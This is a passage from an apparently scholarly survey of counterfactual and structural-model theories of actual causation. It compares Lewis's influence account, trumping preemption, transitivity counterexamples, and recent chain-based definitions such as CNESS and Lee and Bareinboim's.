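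Lewis kept the chain, although this repair may seem to make it unnecessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, once we set the backup aside, the effect should quasi-depend directly on its cause. Lewis's reason was a case suggested by John Etchemendy, in which the laws of nature ensure that the backup is present whenever the cause is. We then cannot find a comparison case without the backup, but we may still be able to find an intermediate event that could have come about without the backup, and reach the effect in two steps. Lewis uses the chain here to get around the backup, and does not appeal to any idea that causes must be connected to their effects.

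Lewis gave up quasi-dependence because of trumping. The process from the sergeant's order to the advance need not be interrupted, so it matches a process in which the major is silent and the advance depends on the sergeant's order. On quasi-dependence, the sergeant's order would therefore count as a cause, even though the major's order trumps it. *Causation as Influence* also concludes that causation may not be intrinsic to a process, even in our world. If so, Hall's thesis of Intrinsicness is also in doubt.

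The example of the soldiers is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Hearing the major might block the sergeant's signal somewhere in each soldier's brain, which would make this an ordinary case of cutting. Lewis admits that nobody knows whether it does, and argues that preemption without cutting is possible because, for all we know, there is no block. But our not knowing what happens in soldiers' brains tells us little about what is possible.

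### Influence and its chains

Lewis's final theory asks when and how the effect would have happened, as well as whether it would have. He still refused to treat a slightly later shattering as a different event. Instead he introduced *alterations* of an event, each with an exact time and manner, and left open whether they are versions of that event or close substitutes for it. C *influences* E if there are

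- a substantial range of alterations of C, none too distant from the actual one: C₁, C₂, and so on
- a range of alterations of E, at least some of them different: E₁, E₂, and so on

such that if C₁ had occurred, E₁ would have occurred, if C₂ had occurred, E₂ would have occurred, and so on.

If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. We showed the same asymmetry in the model by adding "Retreat!" to the major's options.

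Influence is not always transitive, so Lewis defines causation as a chain of influence. He illustrates the need for a chain with an example from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and reads his brain to find out whether he will. He will, so she leaves him alone, but otherwise she would have taken control. Altering Jones's initial brain state would therefore not change his behaviour. But his initial state influences a later event, made up of his brain state after the reading and her decision not to interfere. This event influences his behaviour, since he might have changed course after she had decided to leave him alone. As in other cases of early preemption, Lewis needs two steps to connect the cause to its effect.

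The theory has trouble with larger alterations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if Billy had thrown before Suzy, the bottle would have shattered earlier and differently. Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant to count while allowing similar alterations of Suzy's throw, so he needs some measure of distance.

The theory also counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most of us would call it a cause of the delay and not of the fire. Lewis is willing to count delayers as causes. He also accepts that a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, but thinks we may ignore this influence, much as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it.

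In the Smart Rock case described earlier, the theory fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause. If we altered her throw, or any stage of her rock's flight, the Smart Rock would intervene and the bottle would shatter in exactly the same way and at the same time. Her throw therefore has neither influence on the shattering nor a chain of influence leading to it. It does have a difference chain, because we can hold fixed the fact that the Smart Rock never intervened.

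### A collision in mid-air

Michael Strevens offered a less fanciful case in which a cause seems to lack influence on its effect. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical, tiny lead balls at a jar at the same time and speed. Bruno aims straight at the jar, while Sylvie aims so that her ball will ricochet twice before hitting it. The balls collide in mid-air and exchange paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball flies straight to the jar and shatters it. If she had fired slightly sooner, or a degree to the left, the balls would have missed each other and Bruno's would have shattered the jar at the same moment and in the same way.

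Her firing therefore doesn't seem to influence the shattering. Looking for an intermediate event doesn't seem to help:

- *Before the collision*, altering the position of her ball would prevent the collision, and Bruno's ball would shatter the jar just as hers did.
- *After the collision*, altering her ball's flight would alter the shattering. But altering her firing would only put Bruno's ball in the same place, and on Lewis's view of events this makes no difference, because where a ball came from is not part of what it is like in itself.

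One reply on Lewis's behalf is to consider other alterations. If Sylvie's ball had a different mass or shape just before the collision, the balls would still collide, but the jar would shatter differently. So her firing influences the ball's state just before the collision, and that state influences the shattering. A second chain runs through the ball's flight after the collision, because giving the ball a different surface or electric charge when she fires would change its state during that flight.

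This makes Sylvie's firing a cause, but perhaps to too small a degree. Her firing seems at least as much a cause of the shattering as Bruno's, and if the jar were a national treasure, we would probably blame Sylvie and Bruno equally. On Lewis's theory, influence comes in degrees, and a chain of influence is plausibly no stronger than its weakest link. Each of Sylvie's chains has a link that works through only two kinds of alteration, either mass and shape or surface and charge. Bruno's firing influences the shattering directly through at least four: timing, direction, mass and shape. The theory therefore seems to make his firing more of a cause than hers.

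No single threshold of influence separates causes from backups, because a genuine cause in some cases has less influence than the backup has in others. Lewis therefore can't answer that any influence above some threshold counts equally as causation. Counting kinds of alteration is a crude way to measure influence, and Lewis never claimed that degrees of influence were precise. The objection still has some force, because the chains that let Sylvie's firing count as a cause run through features of the ball that seem to have little to do with why the firing was a cause.

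A causal model gives a simpler chain if it has variables for the collision and for each ball's hitting the jar. Without Sylvie's shot there would have been no collision, and without the collision her ball would not have taken the direct path. If her ball had not hit the jar, the jar would have survived, holding fixed that Bruno's ball did not hit it. This is a difference chain, and Bruno's shot has one too, because the collision also depended on his shot. But the model has to distinguish a hit by Sylvie's ball from an identical hit by Bruno's, which is not possible on Lewis's view of events.

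### Spells with nothing in between

Schaffer, who discovered trumping, gives an example in *Trumping Preemption* (2000) that does not depend on what happens inside anyone's brain. He imagines a law of nature by which the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at 6 p.m., and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer thinks Merlin's spell is clearly a cause and Morgana's is not, because the law applies only to the first spell of the day.

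Bernstein notes in *A Closer Look at Trumping* that no events occur between the spells and the transformation. So nothing cuts off a chain from Morgana's spell, and no series of intermediate events connects Merlin's spell to the transformation. If Merlin's spell is a cause, the case is another possible exception to Locality, like Newtonian gravity.

In a causal model, each spell has an arrow to the transformation, and the equations are the same as in the soldiers example, with Merlin in the major's role. If each caster can only cast the frog spell or do nothing, both spells have one-link sufficiency chains and neither has a difference chain. If Merlin could have turned the prince into a swan instead, only his spell has a chain of either kind. In that case the test for a direct cause distinguishes the two spells, and requiring a chain adds nothing because there are no further links to examine.

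Bernstein argues that trumping is not a separate kind of preemption. She imagines a safe with a time lock that responds at midnight to the first command of the day. At six in the morning one remote control sends a command to lock, at noon another sends the same command, and at midnight the safe locks. The lock could work in two ways. In one, it selects the first command as soon as it arrives, which makes the later one inactive. The equations are then those for early preemption, with C and A for the two commands, D and B for their becoming active, and E for the locking of the safe.

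Alternatively, the lock might keep both commands active and check at midnight which came first. Bernstein considers this a new, "asymmetric" kind of overdetermination, between preemption and the traditional kind. She reports that Hitchcock, and Hall writing with L. A. Paul, have argued that trumping is simply overdetermination.

The argument is convincing for the safe, because some mechanism has to carry out the rule. A defender of trumping can reply that Schaffer's law of magic needs no mechanism. The strength of this reply depends on how far we trust our judgments about magic, and Bernstein suspects that many people have no clear intuitions about it. Miguel (2010), in *Trumping Preemption y causación por obturación*, argues that trumping cannot occur in nature, because every example either involves human action or assumes laws unlike ours. If so, trumping threatens the claim that a chain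 must separate a cause from its backup in every possible world, but not the claim that one does so in ours.

Dyrkolbotn gives another reason to treat trumping as overdetermination. He holds that we should not dismiss a backup as preempted without proof that something blocked it, and that this proof must come from a variable that is not itself a cause of the effect. Billy's failure to hit the bottle is such proof. Nothing similar shows that Morgana's spell was blocked, so by this principle it is also a cause. The principle fits well with a chain requirement, since Billy's rock never hit and his throw therefore also lacks a chain to the effect. But Schaffer would presumably say that the law itself is proof enough.

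### Two events with an equal claim

Lewis did not use symmetric overdetermination to test theories of causation. When two fires reach a building together, he thought it unclear whether each is a cause or only the two combined, but he ruled out that one is a cause and the other is not. All three kinds of chain in the table treat the fires alike and differ only in whether they count both as causes or neither. Quasi-dependence, like the sufficiency chain, counts both.

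Someone who counts neither fire as a cause can still hold that the two together caused the burning, as they do under Halpern's definition. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis treats them as parts of one larger event. The drawback is that neither fire is then a cause on its own.

Swanson argues in *Indeterminacy in Causation* that for some pairs of events it is indeterminate whether one caused the other, and that this allows new ways of thinking about symmetric overdetermination. Lewis had some sympathy for this kind of view, since a theory that left hard cases undecided would explain why we are undecided about them. A given model either contains a chain of direct causes or does not, but it may be unclear which model to use.

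Martin Bunzl noticed that the usual examples of overdetermination, if we look closely, often contain an intermediate event that the two causes bring about jointly. Lewis illustrates this with a neuron that fires vigorously if two others stimulate it and feebly if only one does. Either kind of firing is enough for the effect. With X₁ and X₂ for the two stimulating neurons and V for how strongly the middle one fires, the equations are

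V = X₁ + X₂

E = 1 if V is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Both neurons fire, so V = 2 and E = 1. If we leave out V, the equation is E = X₁ or X₂, and neither neuron has a difference chain to the effect. With V included, both do, because changing either X₁ or X₂ to 0 reduces V to 1, and changing V to 0 prevents the effect. Lewis's 1973 definition gives the same result if a vigorous firing and a feeble one are different events, but he thought our standards for telling events apart were too vague to settle every case.

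He also had to assume that without the vigorous firing, the middle neuron would not have fired at all. The two steps of the chain therefore depend on different changes in V. Stopping one of the stimulating neurons would only have weakened the firing, and a weak firing would still have produced the effect.

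## Whether a chain is enough

The two links of the chain in Lewis's neuron example depend on different changes in the middle neuron's firing. Such a mismatch may be harmless there. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a model in which a similar mismatch is not:

X = A if Z = 1

X = −A if Z = 0

Y = |X|

Suppose A = 5 and Z = 1, so that X = 5 and Y = 5. Changing Z to 0 makes X −5, so Z = 1 is a direct difference-maker for X = 5. Changing X to 3 makes Y 3, so X = 5 is a direct difference-maker for Y = 5. A difference chain therefore leads from Z to Y. But Z affects only the sign of X, and Y is 5 with either sign. The two links depend on mismatched contrasts in the value of X. The first contrast is between 5 and −5, and the second is between 5 and a number with a different absolute value, which no change in Z could produce.

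If a chain of direct causes were enough for causation, Z = 1 would be a cause of Y = 5. Causation would also be transitive whenever chains link causes to their effects, because a chain from A to B and a chain from B to C together form a chain from A to C.

### A switch and a boulder

We could repair the definition of a difference chain by requiring the contrasts to match, so that the new value one link produces is the value we test at the next. This would exclude the last example, but other counterexamples would survive. Lee and Bareinboim describe a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which makes a light flash:

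C₁ = S

C₂ = not S

Y = C₁ or C₂

The switch is at 1, so C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0 and Y = 1. Changing S changes C₁, and changing C₁ while holding C₂ at 0 changes Y. This is a difference chain with matching contrasts, yet the light would have flashed wherever the switch was. In Hall's version, an engineer sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the other track. Most people deny that the engineer caused the train to arrive.

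In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. With B for the boulder's fall, D for the ducking and V for survival, the equations are:

D = B

V = not B or D

All three variables are 1. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and with the boulder coming, he would have died if he had not ducked. The chain is again intact, but it would be absurd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

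The fault here lies in what we hold fixed. At the second link of the switch's chain, we hold C₂ at 0, although moving the switch would have changed it to 1. In the boulder's chain, we keep the boulder falling while we remove the ducking. We can't simply ban holding such facts fixed, because Suzy's chain requires us to hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit.

Halpern and Pearl discuss a medical case with the same structure as the boulder case. Billy's doctor treats him on Monday, so nobody treats him on Tuesday. One dose cures him and two would kill him. Monday's treatment is a cause of his not being treated on Tuesday, which is a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. But he would have been alive on Wednesday even without Monday's treatment. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) adds that Monday's treatment is a cause of Billy's being well on both Tuesday and Wednesday mornings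 but not of his being alive, even though being well implies being alive.

Hall suspected that transitivity fails in such cases because we allow absences to be causes. Halpern and Pearl reply that it fails under their definition whether or not we allow this. The switch example supports them, because its chain contains no absences.

Some stories fit either diagnosis, depending on the model. In an example from Michael McDermott, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he detonates a bomb with his left. If each hand has its own variable, the equations are those of the switch. If a single variable records whether he presses the button with his left hand, his right or neither, the contrasts no longer match, because the bite makes him use his left hand rather than his right, while the explosion depends on his pressing the button rather than not pressing it.

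A sufficiency chain can go wrong even with a single link. Suppose that a switch X selects which of two inputs, Z or Q, reaches a light:

Y = (X and Z) or (not X and Q)

All three inputs are 1. X = 1 and Z = 1 together guarantee the light and Z = 1 alone does not, so X = 1 is a direct NESS cause of Y = 1. But Q would have lit the light if the switch had been at 0. The chain has only one link, so giving up transitivity would not be enough to exclude X = 1 as a cause.

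### Why Lewis and Hall wanted transitivity

Lewis used transitivity to deal with preemption. Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, finds another motive for transitivity in the egalitarian sense of "cause". Lewis lists the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver among the causes of a car crash, and adds that each has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash. Hall says that transitivity helps to make causation egalitarian, because an effect's remote causes are still causes even though we rarely think of them.

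This explains why we hesitate to say that someone's birth caused a bottle to break when he threw a rock at it decades later. The birth may be a cause not worth mentioning. But the same point does not explain our verdict about the dog bite, which happened shortly before the explosion and would be well worth mentioning if it were a cause. An egalitarian also does not need transitivity, since the but-for test treats every event alike and but-for dependence is not transitive.

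Broadbent thinks the best argument for transitivity is that causal relations seem to combine. If you strike the white ball and it knocks the red into the pocket, your stroke caused the collision and the collision caused the red to go in. It is no coincidence that your stroke also caused the red to go in. Anyone who denies that causation is transitive must explain why it so often seems to be.

Hitchcock offers one. In most cases, he says, the last event depends on the first as well as on the one in between, so we can call the first event a cause without tracing a chain. He also argues that our judgments count against Lewis. To find the trainee assassin's chain, we have to imagine his bullet vanishing in mid-air after he has fired it. The hiker's chain is much easier to see, since the story mentions that he ducks and we can easily imagine him staying upright. If we judged causation by such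 chains, we would find the boulder a more obvious cause than the trainee's shot. Someone who defends transitivity must therefore say that we recognise the shot as a cause but miss the boulder, even though the boulder's chain is easier to see.

Hall distinguishes two concepts of causation, production and dependence, which allows a more limited defence of transitivity on which only production is transitive. The hiker's ducking prevents the boulder from hitting him, and the hit would have prevented his survival. This is double prevention, so his survival depends on his ducking but is not produced by it. The railway switch is harder to treat this way, because the train's journey along the left-hand track seems to produce its arrival. Hall at first held that causation in general is transitive and denied that dependence is always enough for it, but he later gave up that view.

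### When a cause of a cause is a cause

Even if causation is not transitive in general, we can ask when it passes along a chain. Halpern has given several conditions for chains of but-for dependence, and the counterexamples suggest a simple pair. Suppose that E depends on D and D depends on C. Then E depends on C if

1. every path from C to E goes through D, and
2. changing C can give D any of its other values.

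To see why, suppose some value of D would have changed E. By condition 2, some change in C gives D that value. By condition 1, that change can affect E only through D, so E changes just as it would have if we had set D directly. The switch fails condition 1 because it also affects the light through the second circuit, and the boulder fails it because its fall threatens the hiker directly. The absolute-value model meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, since Z can turn 5 into −5 but not into 3.

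These conditions are enough for dependence to carry over, but they are not necessary. In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens show that, for variables with two values, if E depends on D and D depends on C, then E depends on C if and only if the opposite of C would not have contributed to E. "Contributed" means that a sufficiency chain would have led from one to the other. The switch fails this condition, because at 0 it would have contributed to the flash through the second circuit. The boulder fails it too, because its not falling would have contributed directly to the hiker's survival. The white ball meets it, because leaving the ball alone would have contributed nothing to the red ball's going in. This explains Broadbent's adding up, because two causal links imply the third causal relation when the condition holds, as it usually does.

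Beckers and Vennekens then propose extending part of this result to causation in general. If C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E unless the opposite of C would have contributed to E. They argue for this with a poisoning. An assassin puts cyanide in a victim's coffee, and someone else adds a liquid that reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. The victim drinks both poisons and dies. Most definitions count adding the liquid as a cause of the death, or at least as part of one. Now suppose that the liquid forms arsenic by reacting with the cyanide instead:

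Arsenic = Liquid and Cyanide

Death = Arsenic or Cyanide

In this version, Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition no longer counts the liquid as a cause. The death would depend on the liquid only if we removed the cyanide, which would also remove the arsenic. But the victim still swallows a lethal dose of arsenic that would not have been there without the liquid, so it is hard to see why the source of the other ingredient should matter. The proposed condition counts the liquid as a cause in both versions.

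This condition is based on a principle that Carolina Sartorio proposed and that Beckers and Vennekens call asymmetry. If an event causes an effect, then its absence would not have caused the same effect. They use the railway switch to prove that asymmetry is inconsistent with transitivity if but-for dependence is enough for causation. The train's journey on the left-hand track depends on the engineer's flipping the switch, and its arrival depends on that journey, so by transitivity the flip causes the arrival. If she had left the switch alone, then by the same argument her not flipping it would have caused the arrival, which asymmetry rules out. Rejecting transitivity seems the least damaging way to resolve the conflict, since asymmetry explains why the flip doesn't seem to cause the arrival.

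### The trainee and the train

When the model of the trainee assassin includes his bullet, it has the same equations as the model of the switch. The bullet corresponds to the first circuit, the supervisor to the second, and the victim's death to the flash. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore count both the trainee's shot and the switch as causes, or neither.

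Halpern and Pearl are willing to count both as causes. They say we should give each railway track its own variable only if we have in mind that a track might fail, and that calling the engineer's action a cause is then not so odd. Brad Weslake instead leaves the bullet out of the trainee's model, because he thinks preemption differs from a switch in having no intermediate variable between the cause and the effect. This gives the right verdicts, but it is a strange rule for anyone who thinks that intermediate events reveal causes.

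Beckers and Vennekens accept that neither is a cause if the backup is certain to work. They imagine a trainee who can only send a train down one of two tracks that rejoin, with the victim tied to the rails beyond the junction. The victim will die whatever the trainee does, and here we do not feel that choosing the track caused the death. In the original story, they suggest, we suspect that the supervisor might have missed or lost her nerve:

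Supervisor = not Trainee and not Nerves

Victim = Trainee or (Supervisor and Accurate)

The story does not settle whether the backup would have lost her nerve or missed. The death therefore possibly depends on the trainee's shot, which they consider enough to call the shot a cause. They admit that deciding which backups to doubt is partly subjective, but regard this as a virtue because people disagree about these stories.

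But doubt about whether the backup would work cannot explain all our judgments. Yablo's Smart Rock is certain to shatter the bottle if Suzy's rock does not, and her throw is still a cause.

### Comparing the cause with its alternative

Beckers and Vennekens turn asymmetry into a definition by keeping the sufficiency chain and adding a condition about what the alternative would have done. C = c causes E = e if and only if

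1. a sufficiency chain leads from C = c to E = e, and
2. for some other value c′, if we set C to c′, no sufficiency chain leads from C = c′ to E = e.

When two fires reach a building together, each passes the test, because either fire guarantees the burning and the absence of a fire does nothing to guarantee it. The switch fails the test because its other position would also have produced the flash, through the second circuit.

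Suzy's throw does not count as a cause either, because a sufficiency chain would have led from her *not* throwing to the shattering. If she had not thrown, her rock would not have hit the bottle. That, together with Billy's throw, would have guaranteed that his rock hit it, which would have guaranteed the shattering. Beckers and Vennekens set late preemption aside in that paper, and say that dealing with it requires information about timing.

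Beckers later weakened the second condition to avoid this result. His Counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, requires a sufficiency chain from C = c to E = e along some path. For some c′, there must also be no sufficiency chain from C = c′ to E = e along the same path or any other path that uses only its variables. The chain from Suzy's throw runs through her hit. Her not throwing would have contributed to the shattering only through Billy's hit, which is not on that path, so her throw is a cause.

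The same change makes the switch count as a cause again, because its chain runs through the first circuit and the other position would have worked through the second. Beckers's reason for the change was that an event makes a difference to *how* an effect comes about if its alternative would have acted by another path. This is plausible for Suzy and the trainee, but it is equally true of the engineer at the railway switch.

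CNESS still rejects the boulder, because its absence would have guaranteed the hiker's survival directly, and the direct arrow uses only variables already on the boulder's path. The single-link switch and the absolute-value model fail for a similar reason, since in each the alternative would have acted along the same path. If we replace the two circuits with one variable that records which circuit is live, if any, CNESS rejects that switch as well. The verdict on a switch therefore depends on whether the modeller gives its two routes separate variables.

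Lewis's neuron example is a problem for both definitions. If one stimulating neuron had not fired, its silence and the other neuron's firing would together have guaranteed a feeble firing in the middle neuron, which is enough for the effect. The silence would therefore have had a sufficiency chain to the effect along the same path. Under both definitions, neither stimulating neuron was a cause, although each counts as one if we leave the middle neuron out.

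### Requiring every intermediate to be a cause

Lee and Bareinboim's definition, published in May 2026, requires more of the chain itself. It starts from a change of X from x to some other value x′, together with changes to some other variables, the *witnesses*, if we need them. A witness can take any value, but it must be a variable that changing X to x′ would not have affected. X = x causes Y = y if some such combination meets three conditions:

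1. The combined change alters Y, and no smaller set of the same variables could alter it.
2. Some path from X to Y avoids the witnesses, and every event between X and Y on this path changes and is itself a cause of Y = y.
3. If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the first two conditions for Y = y.

The restriction on witnesses excludes the switch as a cause. Moving it affects both circuits, so we can hold neither fixed, and the light flashes whether or not the switch is moved. The boulder is excluded for the same reason, since its fall affects the ducking. But with the two fires, putting out one does not affect the other, so we can use the second fire as a witness. If we suppose it absent, the burning depends on the first.

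For Suzy, the witness is Billy's throw. The bottle survives if neither throws, but removing only one throw would not have saved it. Her hit also doesn't happen when neither throws, and it is a cause of the shattering by the same test. If she had not thrown, that omission would have failed the first condition, because adding her throw guarantees that the bottle shatters. Her throw is therefore a cause. Billy's is not, because the only path from his throw goes through his hit, which is absent both in the actual situation and when neither throws.

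The third condition is needed for the single-link switch. We can make the light depend on the switch by supposing that the second input is off. But if the switch had been at 0, we could have made the light depend on that position by supposing that the first input was off. Each position passes the first two conditions, so the third rules out both as causes.

The table gives the verdicts on Lee and Bareinboim's three main test cases, with those of a sufficiency chain alone for comparison.

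| | Switch | Suzy's throw (late preemption) | One of two fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency chain alone | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

Only the last row matches common opinion in all three columns. The definition also counts each of Lewis's stimulating neurons as a cause. It does not count the liquid that reacts with the cyanide, since removing the cyanide would by itself prevent the death.

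Lee and Bareinboim's formal statement of the second condition requires each intermediate event to be a cause with the *same* witnesses as the original cause. This creates a difficulty for the example of the match that lights two fuses to one bomb. Without witnesses, the explosion depends on the match but not on either fuse. Taken literally, the definition would then imply that the match did not cause the explosion.

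Lee and Bareinboim's appendix shows that they do not intend this. They work through a firing squad example with the same equations, in which a captain orders two riflemen to shoot. To show that one rifleman's shot is a cause, they suppose the other does not fire, which is a new witness. They conclude that the captain's order was a cause of the death. Their algorithm likewise tests each intermediate event afresh. So the match does count as a cause, and the formal statement should let each intermediate event have its own witnesses.

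Lee and Bareinboim's definition has more trouble with early preemption, as when Billy holds back because Suzy throws. This case has the same equations as the switch, so the definition rejects Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering. One of their remedies comes from the legal doctrine that a voluntary act can break a causal chain. They treat Billy's decision as a starting point, remove the arrow leading to it and hold it at its actual value. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw.

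This remedy is not available when the backup is a machine, and then even a but-for cause can fail the test. Suppose that turning on the power starts a main pump, and that a backup pump starts if the power is on but the main pump is not running:

Main = Power

Backup = Power and not Main

Water = Main or Backup

The power is on, the main pump runs and water flows. Without power, neither pump would run and no water would flow. But the main pump is not a cause of the flow by Lee and Bareinboim's definition. Stopping it would start the backup pump, so we cannot hold the backup fixed, and cutting the power would by itself stop the water. The paths through the backup pump also fail, because that pump is off with or without power. Every path from the power to the water therefore fails the second condition, even if we allow each intermediate event its own witnesses, so turning on the power does not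 count as a cause of the flow.

Beckers and Vennekens's definition and CNESS both count turning on the power as a cause, since both accept every but-for cause. Both require each event in the chain to contribute to the next, but neither requires the main pump itself to be a cause of the flow.

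## Finer models and continuous time

Whether a cause is direct depends on which events the model includes. If Suzy is the only one throwing, the single equation Shatter = Throw makes her throw a direct cause of the shattering. If we add a variable for her rock's hitting the bottle, the equations become:

Hit = Throw

Shatter = Hit

Her throw is now an indirect cause, although nothing about the throw has changed. We could also add the rock's position halfway through its flight, a quarter of the way through, and so on. Whether a cause is direct then seems to depend on the modeller's choices and not on the world.

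But continuity requires only that a chain exist, and her throw has one in both models. The objection is serious only if adding a variable can create or destroy a chain, which it sometimes can.

### Full and partial mediators

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald explains which added variables matter. A variable W mediates between X and Z if X is a parent of W and W is a parent of Z. W *fully* mediates if X drops out of Z's equation once W is in the model, as Suzy's throw does when we add her hit, and only *partially* mediates if X stays in the equation.

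Adding a partial mediator can change the verdict. Take the crude model of Suzy's and Billy's throws that leaves out both hits, Shatter = Suzy or Billy. As with the two fires, both throws have sufficiency chains and neither has a difference chain. Now add one variable, for Billy's rock hitting the bottle:

BillyHit = Billy and not Suzy

Shatter = Suzy or BillyHit

Suzy's throw appears in both equations, so BillyHit partially mediates between her throw and the shattering. Her throw now has a difference chain, because the bottle doesn't shatter if we remove the throw and hold BillyHit at 0. Billy's throw no longer has a sufficiency chain. The standard model also has a variable for Suzy's hit, but as McDonald points out, we don't need it to get this result.

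The same equations fit a story about a king whose bodyguard puts an antidote in his coffee every morning. One day an assassin plans to poison the coffee but changes her mind, and the king survives. In a model where he survives if there is no poison or there is antidote, the antidote has a sufficiency chain to his survival. It loses that chain when we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, because there is no poison to neutralise.

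Refining a model can also remove a chain from a genuine cause. If a match lights two fuses, either of which can set off an explosion, the model Explosion = Match has a difference chain from the match to the explosion. Adding a variable for only one of the fuses gives Explosion = Match or Fuse, where the arrow from the match to the explosion stands for the other fuse. This model has no difference chain from the match to the explosion, but it still has a joint chain and a sufficiency chain. A but-for cause always keeps its sufficiency chain when variables are added, as long as the model stays finite and accurate, because the proof that the chain exists applies to every such model.

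### Preemption without intermediate events

Lee and Bareinboim argue that a model without intermediate events cannot distinguish preemption from a switch. Let X stand for Suzy's throw, B for Billy's readiness to throw if she doesn't, and Y for the shattering:

Y = X or (B and not X)

Billy is ready, so B is 1 and the equation becomes Y = X or not X. The light has the same equation if we leave the two circuits out of the model of the switch. Therefore, any definition that uses only the equations and actual values must reject Suzy's throw as a cause if it rejects the switch.

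This is right only if we treat Billy's readiness as fixed. If B remains a variable, the equation is equivalent to Y = X or B, which is the equation for the two fires. Under Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, both Suzy's throw and Billy's readiness are then causes. If B is fixed at 1, Y is 1 whatever X is, so X is not a parent of Y and the model has no path to test. Neither version gives the usual verdict on preemption, which suggests that the model is at fault.

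Lee and Bareinboim offer two remedies. One is to add intermediate events, as in the standard model of late preemption. The other is to let the outcome variable record *how* the effect came about. In their example, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server. If the server keeps only the first file, which is Alice's, the outcome is "Alice's file". Without Alice it would have been "Bob's file", but without Bob it would still have been "Alice's file", so only Alice is a cause. If the server keeps only the last file, only Bob is a cause, and if it merges the files, both are. In all three cases, if we record only whether the server has a file, we get the equation for the two fires.

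The second remedy resembles treating a slightly different shattering as a different event, which counts too many things as causes. Lee and Bareinboim reply that a "why" question implies a contrast. When we ask why the bottle shattered, we usually mean why it shattered instead of staying whole, so every way of shattering counts as the same outcome. But then the outcome variable has only two values again and no longer distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. We need intermediate events to answer the ordinary question, and even those don't help Lee and Bareinboim's definition handle early preemption.

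### Gallow's demand for stable verdicts

Gallow wants a theory whose verdicts don't depend on the choice of model. If two correct models both contain C and E, the theory should say the same about whether C caused E in each. He also gives two rules for simplifying a correct model:

- We may drop a variable whose value comes from outside the model and put its actual value into the equations, as when we take the oxygen for granted in explaining why a match lit.
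- We may drop an intermediate variable that has one parent and at most one child, if no arrow runs directly from the parent to the child.

Either way, every remaining equation must still be able to produce every value of its variable, which rules out equations like Y = (X or not X).

Lewis's 1973 theory does not meet Gallow's demand, because dropping the trainee assassin's bullet from the model breaks the chain of stepwise dependence. Halpern's definition doesn't meet it either. In early preemption, let C be Suzy's throw, D her hit and E the shattering. If we take Billy's readiness for granted and drop the variable for his hit, we get:

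D = C

E = D or not C

We can no longer hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, so Suzy's throw is not a cause by Halpern's definition, although it was a cause in the fuller model.

Difference chains survive both simplifications. The first makes no difference to them because the test for a direct difference-maker already holds the dropped variable at its actual value. For the second, suppose we drop V, which lies between P and Q:

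1. If P → V → Q was part of a difference chain, some other value of V would have changed Q. V's equation can produce every value of V, so some change in P gives V that value. P is therefore a direct difference-maker for Q in the simpler model.
2. Conversely, if changing P changes Q in the simpler model, it does so by changing V. Both links therefore pass the test in the fuller model.
3. If V is not on the chain but affects Q, holding P fixed in the simpler model has the same effect as holding V fixed in the fuller one.

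The example still contains the chain C, D, E, because E changes if we set D to 0 while holding C at 1.

Sufficiency chains are less stable. Suppose that either of two fires will burn down a building if there is oxygen, so that E = O and (X₁ or X₂), and that every variable is 1. Each fire has a sufficiency chain to the burning, since a fire and oxygen together guarantee it and oxygen alone does not. But Gallow's first rule lets us take the second fire for granted, which reduces the equation to E = O. This removes the arrow from the first fire to the burning, and the sufficiency chain with it.

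Someone who accepts Gallow's rules and his demand must therefore deny that either fire is a cause by itself. Gallow similarly suggests that when two events each suffice to prevent a third, they may jointly cause its absence although neither does so individually. But the fire example could equally count against the first rule, because the simplified model leaves out the fact that the first fire could have burned the building down without the second.

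Stability also doesn't make difference chains sufficient for causation, since one still runs from the boulder to the hiker's survival. Gallow adds conditions about which values depart from their defaults, and applies them to the two ends of a path and to certain points where another path leaves or rejoins it. He has good reason not to apply them to every event on the path, since a simpler model might omit some of those events.

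### Which models are apt

Gallow's rules cover what we can remove from a correct model, but not whether the original model is missing something. McDonald proposes a condition for this, Evident Mediation. A model is apt only if it includes every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables if we added it, provided the model would still be accurate. The crude model of the two throws fails this condition. So does Explosion = Match, which means a defender of difference chains can't deal with the two fuses by leaving them out.

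The condition may seem impossible to meet, because a cue ball sends another ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks that second ball, it doesn't dissolve, and so on indefinitely. McDonald replies that if nothing is around to block the ball, whether something blocks it doesn't depend on the strike, so a variable for blocking would not be a mediator. We need that variable only if the model already includes a possible obstacle. We can leave out any number of full mediators, including the infinitely many in a continuous process.

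It may still be hard to tell whether a model is apt. McDonald accepts that we partly judge this by whether the model agrees with our intuitions, and that someone who dislikes a verdict can always claim that a partial mediator is missing. The burden is then on them to produce the mediator. Otherwise, a defender of chains could blame the model whenever no chain seemed to link a cause to its effect.

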